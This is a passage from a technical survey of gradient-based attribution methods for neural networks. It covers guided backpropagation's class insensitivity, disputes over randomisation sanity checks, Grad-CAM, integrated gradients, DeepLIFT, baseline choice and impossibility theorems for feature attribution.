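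- They kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights. The guided map looked almost the same as before, background filtering included. Randomising the first convolutional layer alone made it blurry.

The panda result is weaker evidence than the other two. Raw gradients fluctuate and can change sharply between nearby images, so a large change doesn't prove that the gradient reflects the network's decision. But a map for "busby" that is practically identical to the map for "panda" can't show why the label changed.

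### Backward rules that forget the class

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward signal. Sixt and colleagues analysed eight of these, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and found that all except DeepLIFT lose the information from the late layers. They proved why this happens for one group of the methods.

The methods in this group, including a popular variant of LRP, divide each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions to its activation, and ignore negative contributions. Each layer therefore multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every incoming signal into a multiple of the same vector.

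Suppose each layer has two units and passes the signal (s, t) down as

(0.6s + 0.4t, 0.4s + 0.6t).

Suppose one class starts with the signal (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer the signals are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which are still easy to tell apart. After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and the two maps will look the same. If we change the first 0.4 to −0.4, the two signals stay at right angles through any number of layers. Negative entries therefore keep the classes distinguishable down to the pixels.

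To measure the loss in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and propagated both back to the image. With most modified rules, including guided backpropagation, the two resulting signals pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The ordinary gradient doesn't have this problem, and neither does DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other at each layer. When they removed this interaction from DeepLIFT, it also began to lose information about the class, which is good evidence that the lack of interaction causes the problem.

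The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which keeps the signs of the weights and adds a ReLU that makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for this case.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, try to explain both kinds of failure together. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only rules all delete terms that point away from the current activations, so each layer's backward signal moves closer to what that layer computed on the forward pass. Random weights don't disturb this process as long as they point in all directions equally, even if they aren't Gaussian. Their theory predicts that deleting most of the late weights, instead of randomising them, should change the maps, and it did in VGG-16.

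Zheng and colleagues conclude that a guided map shows which information from the image reached the network's upper layers and shouldn't be read as a score for each pixel. They tested this by feeding guided maps back into a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's original predictions were more often correct when the guided map alone reproduced the decision. A guided map may therefore help judge whether the surviving information is sufficient for the decision, but this differs from identifying which pixels decided the class.

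### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues assume in their tests that the right map for a trained network differs from the right map for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that it may not. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map will probably highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should. The similarity then comes from the task and isn't evidence about the method.

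They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first photograph's group of five classes, so the other photograph was irrelevant. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation also passed when the network had to name either a digit or a shape drawn beside it.

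These results can be reconciled with the finding that guided maps ignore the class. The baboon was irrelevant to every class the network could choose, so the network could learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation is sensitive to those layers. The tasks don't test whether the map can separate evidence for one available class from evidence for another. Testing that would require an image with objects from two of the classes, and a map for each class.

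Another problem, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), is that the tests reward noise. The usual similarity measure includes the covariance between two maps, so a method that produces pure random noise gets the best possible score, because its maps are unrelated to each other. Raw gradient maps are grainy, which could explain some of their success in these tests.

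Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network's weights should only partly change a good map. If the early layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay dark on the map whatever the later weights are. Large activations also tend to influence the output strongly, even through random weights. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may barely change the output. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after such a change were still clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

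They also compared the methods by blurring the 30 highest-scored regions of an image one by one and recording the drop in the class probability, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation did substantially better here than the raw gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This shows that its bright regions matter to the network, but not that they are specific to the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map that copied the object's edges for every class would do just as well. Guided backpropagation did much worse on ROAR and in the comparison with experts' boxes around pneumonia.

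Binder and colleagues cite earlier work by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passed the weight test once the comparison used signed scores. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient × input and LRP pass by letting the classes compete for each pixel, using the gradients of all the logits instead of one.

Binder and colleagues agree that randomising a network should change its maps. They recommend using the tests only to detect whether a method's map changes at all, not to rank the methods whose maps do. That seems right, because a method that gives the same map after the network's last layer has been randomised can't explain a choice between classes, but a large change in the map isn't evidence that the original was correct.

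### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

One way to bring the class back is to stop the backward pass before it reaches the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, do this at the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient of the class logit S with respect to every value in the grid Aᵏ of each channel k.
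2. Average the gradient over the grid to get a single weight αₖ for the channel.
3. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative results to zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Since the layers above this point use the true gradient, the Grad-CAM map can change with the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog, while guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both. On ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for raw gradients.

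Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. The grid in VGG-16 is 14 × 14, so each value covers a 16 × 16 pixel square of an image 224 pixels wide. Grad-CAM can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether it is the stripes or the ears. Saturation can also still hide evidence, because the weights αₖ are averages of ordinary gradients. If a and b in the small network were the outputs of two channels, both would get a weight of zero at a = b = 1, and Grad-CAM would show nothing.

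To recover the detail, Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 people online maps made from photographs containing objects from two categories, and asked which category each map depicted. They answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

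They also compared the maps with the effect of masking patches in 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Adding fine detail to Grad-CAM's coarse map raised the correlation by only 0.007, so the coarse map accounts for nearly all of the improvement over guided backpropagation. Even the highest of the three correlations is rather weak.

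Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so it misses whatever either one misses. The location of the highlight comes from Grad-CAM and depends on the class, but the detail inside it comes from guided backpropagation and depends little on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the map for "tiger cat" highlights the stripes, which help identify this kind of cat. But stripes have strong edges, and guided backpropagation would probably show them for any class whose Grad-CAM map covered the cat. The picture is therefore poor evidence that the network used the stripes rather than the animal's general shape.

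Grad-CAM's class-specific maps have limits too. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM still located the cat and the dog when they asked for those classes, which they count as robustness. This is useful for locating objects but less reassuring as an explanation of the network's output, because the probabilities of both classes were practically zero and neither map shows this.

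### Use since 2025

Researchers still use guided backpropagation. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies the 2014 rule to the logits of a network that classifies heart recordings, to measure how much each part of the recording matters. The analysis of image recovery suggests that if the network's filters each cover a short stretch of the signal, a guided map could follow the shape of the heartbeat whatever class it was computed for. Comparing the maps for two classes, or randomising the last layer, would test this with little computation.

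The randomisation tests are also still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to the maps of a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It concludes that the maps highlight the regions the model actually uses. The test can't establish this, because pure noise also does well on it. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey give guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails sanity checks and attribute the failure to its modified backward rule.

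## Integrated gradients and other comparisons with a reference input

Guided backpropagation can't recover a saturated feature because it still starts from the network's state at the input, where the feature's effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients run the ordinary backward pass at many inputs, from a baseline that represents the absence of features to the input itself. If the score rises along the way, the gradients there show which features raised it.

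### The integral and its sum

For an input x, a baseline x′ and a class score S, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′).

As α goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. Each feature's score is therefore the feature's change from baseline to input, times its average gradient along the line. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the input.

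The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, let s(α) be the class score at the point α. By the chain rule,

s′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives S(x) − S(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of all the IGᵢ.

This derivation needs the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. That usually holds in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps only when a unit switches on or off. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point, so its integrated gradients don't exist. Software still returns values for them. If a network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and the program takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, the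 entire attribution goes to x₂.

The function F = min(1, a + b) + 0.1c, whose raw gradient at (1, 1, 1) showed only the minor feature c, is easy to integrate by hand. On the line from (0, 0, 0), all three features equal α, so a + b = 2α. The gradient is (1, 1, 0.1) until α = ½ and (0, 0, 0.1) after that. The averages are

(0.5, 0.5, 0.1),

and each feature changed by 1, so these are also the scores. They add up to 1.1, the difference between F(1, 1, 1) = 1.1 and F(0, 0, 0) = 0. The features a and b now rank first.

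Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so a program approximates it:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps m.
2. Make m inputs that lie 1/m, 2/m and so on of the way from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the ordinary gradient at each one and average the m gradients.
4. Multiply each feature's average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Check that the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), and increase m if they don't.

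With ten steps, F gets about (0.4, 0.4, 0.1). These sum to 0.9 instead of 1.1, so the check in step 5 reveals the error. With a hundred steps, the sum is 1.08. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a raw gradient.

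In two of their applications, the scores exposed a fault in the network. One network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule got identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The second case is better evidence for the method because the researchers could confirm the flaw by inspecting the network's design.

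### The uniqueness claim and its corrections

Completeness by itself permits absurd results, since a method could give the whole difference to the first pixel of every image. Sundararajan and colleagues add three requirements:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Sensitivity(b), also called dummy: a feature on which the output never depends gets zero.
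- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

They claimed that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along a straight or curved path from the baseline to the input, meet all four requirements. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and their values equal each other in the input and also in the baseline.

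The first claim came from a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about dividing a project's cost among its users. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that neither condition holds for neural networks and that the claim is false without them.

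A path that turns back on itself shows the problem. Take S = x₁x₂ and go once round the unit square before finishing at (1, 1):

(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1).

Adding up the gradients along this path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the other three requirements also hold. But x₁'s score is negative even though raising x₁ can never lower the product. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths by also requiring that, if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its present value never lowers the output, no feature gets a negative score. This leaves only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such paths.

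The second claim also needed correction. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that other paths also preserve symmetry, because a path can follow the straight line whenever two features have matching values and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by requiring that the scores not depend on units, so that the attributions are the same whether a model receives a temperature in Fahrenheit or in Celsius. Among single paths without reversals, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. They prove three other characterisations from different sets of requirements, but doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

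The corrected theorems justify how integrated gradients divide up a difference in output, but they don't help anyone choose the baseline that determines this difference.

### DeepLIFT's differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, the method by Shrikumar and colleagues that did best at erasing parts of digits, also compares the input with a reference, but needs only one backward pass. It first runs the network on both the input and the reference and records how much each unit's value differs between them. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with a ratio,

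multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input).

In F, the saturated part is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Between the reference (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = ½, although the ReLU's slope at (1, 1, 1) is zero. Multiplying ½ by the weights gives a and b scores of 0.5 each, the same as with integrated gradients.

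The ratios prevent another error. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x passes 10, even though the output is still close to 0. DeepLIFT gives x a score equal to the output.

The drawback is that multiplying ratios layer by layer doesn't always give the right ratio for the whole network, whereas the chain rule for derivatives is exact. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that compute the same function:

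f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g differ only in whether the subtraction of 1 comes before or after the first ReLU. At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both outputs are 1. In f, the input of the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is ½ and its scores are (1.5, −0.5). In g, the input of the last ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are (2, −1). Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. Rewriting a network without changing any of its outputs could therefore change its DeepLIFT maps.

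Rescale also has trouble with functions that need two features at once. The simplest example is min(x₁, x₂). With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Rescale gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, even though the output would be zero without x₂. Integrated gradients give the same scores, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the line from the reference to the input, and the gradient is nonzero only for the smaller feature.

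DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative changes in a unit's input and averages the effect each has when applied first and when applied second. Suppose a network computes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), the ReLU receives a change of +1 from x₁ and one of −3 from x₂. The +1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if applied first and by 0 if applied second, so its average effect is ½. By the same reasoning, the average effect of the −3 is −½. RevealCancel therefore credits each feature with half of the network's output.

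Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective whether (1, 0) or (½, ½) is the better attribution for the minimum. The first shows which feature limited the output. But someone asking which features the output relied on would call the zero for x₂ a miss, since removing x₂ removes the whole output.

### The TAL1 and GATA1 experiment

Shrikumar and colleagues tested these methods on artificial DNA, where they knew which letters determined the class. TAL1 and GATA1 are proteins that regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. The researchers generated random sequences of 200 letters and planted up to three copies of a motif at random positions. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. They trained a network with two convolutional layers to predict whether each sequence contained both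 motifs, whether it contained GATA1's and whether it contained TAL1's.

They used the average frequency of each letter as the reference. They multiplied both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation by the difference between the input and this reference, because they had found that guided backpropagation did worse on DNA without this step. In each test sequence, they located the five best matches to each motif and, for each match, added up the importance that each method gave to its letters.

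The misses occurred on the question of whether a sequence contained both motifs. In sequences that did, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even though the TAL1 motif was part of the evidence for the class. The failure resembles the one on min(x₁, x₂), where a feature gets no credit because the other one limits the output. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel had no such misses.

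Guided backpropagation had no misses on this question either, but it gave TAL1's motif positive importance on the question about GATA1, to which TAL1 is irrelevant. On the question about both motifs, it scored TAL1 about the same whether or not GATA1's motif was present, so its scores did not show that the network needed the two together.

Gradient × input and guided backpropagation also overrated weak matches. Their scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly rose after that, as expected from units like ReLU(x − 10). They could therefore overemphasize a chance sequence that only partly resembled a motif.

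The known motifs make this a cleaner test than one based on hand-drawn boxes around objects. But it involved one small network and simulated sequences, and DeepLIFT's own developers designed it. RevealCancel also needed some tuning. It picked up less noise when they used it only in the fully connected layer and kept Rescale in the convolutional ones.

### Black pixels and the choice of baseline

Every integrated gradients score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline. With the usual black baseline, this factor is zero for black pixels, so they always get a score of zero, however the network uses them. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a blackbird as an example, and *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows the effect on photographs of ski masks.

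Suppose a detector for dark birds computes S = sky − bird from the brightness of two pixels. Given a white sky (1) and a black bird (0), it outputs 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the sky pixel a score of 1 and the bird pixel a score of 0. With a white baseline, the scores are reversed, even though the network and the photograph are the same. Both results satisfy completeness, because S is 0 for an all-black or all-white picture, so the scores must sum to 1 in either case.

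Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal of its own. The second condition matters because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and a map that used it as the baseline would partly show the microscope. They consider both black images and random noise acceptable, though black may give cleaner edges. For text, they use vectors of zeros, which correspond to no actual word. They justify this by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against, and using several references if there is no clear answer.

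Averaging scores over several baselines is the most direct fix for the vanishing black pixels. In the bird example, averaging the scores from the black and white baselines gives each pixel ½. Expected Gradients, a method from 2021, draws its baselines from the training images, so a pixel's score is zero only if the pixel matches all of them or the network ignores it. The scores add up to the network's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. Averaging requires a separate integral for each baseline.

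Sarpong and Commey list five choices that a set of attributions depends on, including the reference and the path, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The bird example shows why this reporting is useful, because a reader who doesn't know the reference can't tell whether a dark pixel in the map was irrelevant or just black in the input image.

### Flat stretches of the path

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that a stretch of the path where the output barely changes can supply most of the map, though in theory it should add little. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each photograph, they found the point on the path where the logit had made 90% of its total rise, and computed separate maps for the stretches before and after that point.

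The scores in the late map added up to only 10% of the difference in output, but many individual scores were large, and the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. Similar cancellation could have produced the flat curves for dimmed photographs. The table shows the ratio of the late map's summed absolute scores to the early map's, and how well each map ranked the pixels. The ranking score is higher if the output drops quickly when the top-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when the bottom-ranked pixels are removed first.

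| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path before the 90% point | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of late map / size of early map | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Ranking score, early map | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Ranking score, whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Ranking score, late map | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

In all three networks, the late map was larger and ranked the pixels worse. Using only the early part of the path, which Miglani and colleagues call Split IG, improved the ranking and made the map more stable when they added noise to the image. Split IG gives up only the last 10% of completeness. However, the improvement over the whole path is modest, and the test replaced pixels with the baseline value without retraining the network. As is usual with such tests, the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on.

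*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, a variant from April 2026, shifts the weight in the opposite direction, toward gradients near the input. It averages the map over baselines drawn from the line between the original baseline and the input. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues prove that, if all points on the line are equally likely, this is equivalent to multiplying the gradient at each point by α. If the gradients contain random noise that is independent from point to point, the variance of each score falls to a third.

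But the scores shrink as well. In a linear model every score is halved, while the typical error falls only to 0.58 of its original size, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the scores. The weighting also reverses part of the correction for saturated features. For the function F, the scores become (0.125, 0.125, 0.05), so c's score relative to a's rises from a fifth to two fifths, which is closer to the raw gradient. The scores also no longer add up to the difference in output between the input and the original baseline. Kamalov and colleagues tested the method only on three functions of three variables, with artificial noise added to the gradients, so there is no evidence yet that it improves maps of real networks.

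### Blurred and adaptive paths

Other fixes change the path between the two endpoints while keeping both endpoints, or at least the input, the same. When both endpoints are fixed, every path gives the same total, so changing the path can only move credit between features. Kavak and Wachinger point out that it can't do even that if the features don't interact, meaning that the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

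The order in which we change the inputs determines which one gets credit when we move from (0, 0) to (1, 3) in min(x₁, x₂). If we raise x₁ first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit. If we raise x₂ first, x₁ gets it all. Averaging over both orders gives ½ each, which is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, the number of orders is the factorial of 10,000, so computing an exact average over them is infeasible.

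Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Blurring usually lightens a black pixel by mixing in its surroundings, so the pixel's value changes along the path and it can get credit.

Guided integrated gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the network's gradients to determine the path from the baseline to the input. (It is unrelated to guided backpropagation.) Kapishnikov and colleagues blamed grainy maps on noise that builds up along the straight-line path, so at each step their method moves the pixels with the smallest gradients and leaves the others for later. The method still satisfies completeness because the path runs from the baseline to the input. It generally doesn't satisfy linearity, because the path for a sum of two networks may differ from the path for either one. A black pixel still receives zero attribution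 with a black baseline, because each pixel moves directly from its baseline value to its input value, and here the two are the same.

### Paths from generative models

Researchers have also used generative models, which produce realistic images, to find better paths, because a half-darkened photograph looks unlike anything the classifier saw in training and the classifier's gradients there may be unreliable. A flow or diffusion model is trained to turn random noise into a picture. Running it backwards from a photograph gives a noise image, and one can integrate the classifier's gradient along the steps in between.

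This changes the baseline as well as the path, so an improvement could come from either. Kavak and Wachinger separated the two. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of pets and a collection of flowers, with two classifiers for each, and two generative models: PixelDiT, whose paths are fairly straight, and a diffusion model with more curved ones. They then removed one ingredient at a time:

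- They replaced the model's path with a straight line between the same two endpoints.
- They kept the straight lines but shuffled the noise images, so that each photograph got a baseline made from another one.
- They dropped the generative model and drew a straight line from ordinary random noise.

Each comparison had 48 tests covering nine measures of quality. The table shows in how many tests the simpler version was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

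| Comparison | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against the model's path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Another image's noise against the image's own | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Random noise and a straight line against the full method | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The curved path clearly made results worse for the diffusion model. For PixelDiT, it improved results slightly more often than it worsened them. The last row is the most useful in practice because it shows that plain noise, which takes almost no compute to produce, usually does at least as well as the full generative method.

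They then averaged the results over straight lines from 16 random noise images. The next table compares this with older methods. Deletion and insertion measure the class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed from the image or added back. The third column gives the share of photographs in which the highest-scored pixel lay on the object, and the last gives the map's similarity to the map for another class chosen at random.

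| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top pixel on object | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, absolute value | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.840 | 0.530 |
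| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| One noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

With a black baseline, integrated gradients did slightly better than the raw gradient on deletion and on locating the object, but worse on insertion and on telling classes apart. With 16 noise baselines, they did much better than the raw gradient on all four measures.

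The averaged version uses 16 times as many gradients, but that doesn't fully explain its better results. Kavak and Wachinger ran a control that used the same amount of computation to average 16 different paths from a single noise image. Averaging over 16 baselines did significantly better than this control in 40 of 48 tests and worse in one.

However, the deletion and insertion figures probably exaggerate the advantage of noise over black. These tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is likely to be closer to the middle of the noise than to black. A black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, even though replacing them with this colour can change the output. The last two columns don't have this problem, and the noise baselines also perform best there.

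Kavak and Wachinger report further problems with some generative methods. DDPath averages gradients without accounting for how far each pixel moved, so it loses completeness and behaves more like SmoothGrad. DiffIG trains its paths to do well on the same measure used to judge them, although it keeps 96% to 99% of its best score without this guidance. They did not test methods that use variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a small set of numbers and trace the path through those numbers, so the question is still open for these methods.

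### One score per feature

Better baselines and paths can't give a saliency map every desirable property. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that no saliency map can have both completeness and a property they call weak dependence, though both seem reasonable. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function, w·x + b, within each one. Weak dependence requires the map to be the same throughout a region, because the network responds to changes in the same way everywhere in it. The raw gradient has this property, since it equals w.

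If completeness means that the scores add up to the output, or to its difference from a baseline, then the scores can't stay constant within a region, because the output changes as x moves through it. Srinivas and Fleuret use a broader definition, under which the output must be computable from the map and the input together. A map that is constant within a region fails this too, because it has only D numbers, while a linear function of D features has D + 1, the D weights and the constant b. This assumes that the map doesn't pack two numbers into one, for example by interleaving their digits, which no practical method does.

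They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give these scores:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but x₂ has the higher score at the first input, the two tie at the second, and x₁ has the higher score at the third. A measure of contribution should change in this way, because the early part of each path runs through the region where x₂ matters more. That part makes up two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret, however, find the change in ranking counter-intuitive.

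Their way out is to give scores to the network's constants as well as its features. For a ReLU network with constants bⱼ,

S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ,

which is exact and needs no baseline. In a convolutional network, each constant acts at every position of a grid, so one can draw its contribution as a picture and add it to the map.

This full-gradient decomposition satisfies both properties, but it doesn't recover a saturated feature. For F at (1, 1, 1), written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) + 0.1c, it gives 0.1 to c, 1 to the constant in front of the ReLU, and nothing to a or b. These values add up to the output, but someone who wants to know which inputs produced it learns no more about a and b than from the raw gradient. For that purpose, it seems simpler to accept that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities and compute the one needed.

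### What a complete score can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how a model behaves. The result applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

Let A(x) = x, and let B(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75), which rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls. Both functions are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A and lowers B. If x were the income of someone who had been refused a loan, they could not tell from the score whether earning a little more would help. The same problem can arise with more features, because linearity lets us add functions of the other features without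 changing the score of x.

We can answer this question from the raw gradient, which is 1 for A and −2 for B, but not from complete scores. Those divide up the whole change in output from the baseline to the input.

The theorem assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include pairs such as A and B, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It describes the worst case, so complete scores could still be a good guide in practice if training rarely produced functions that turn around just before the input. The warning still matters because people do read a positive score as advice to increase the feature, although defenders of integrated gradients can fairly reply that completeness was never meant to predict the effect of small changes.

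Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing it directly by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether x should go up, one can raise it slightly and look at the output. This works best for questions about a few features, since an image has too many combinations of pixels to try them all. Using the raw gradient instead doesn't fully avoid such limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) contains impossibility results for gradient explanations too, many of which also apply to methods built from the gradient, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.
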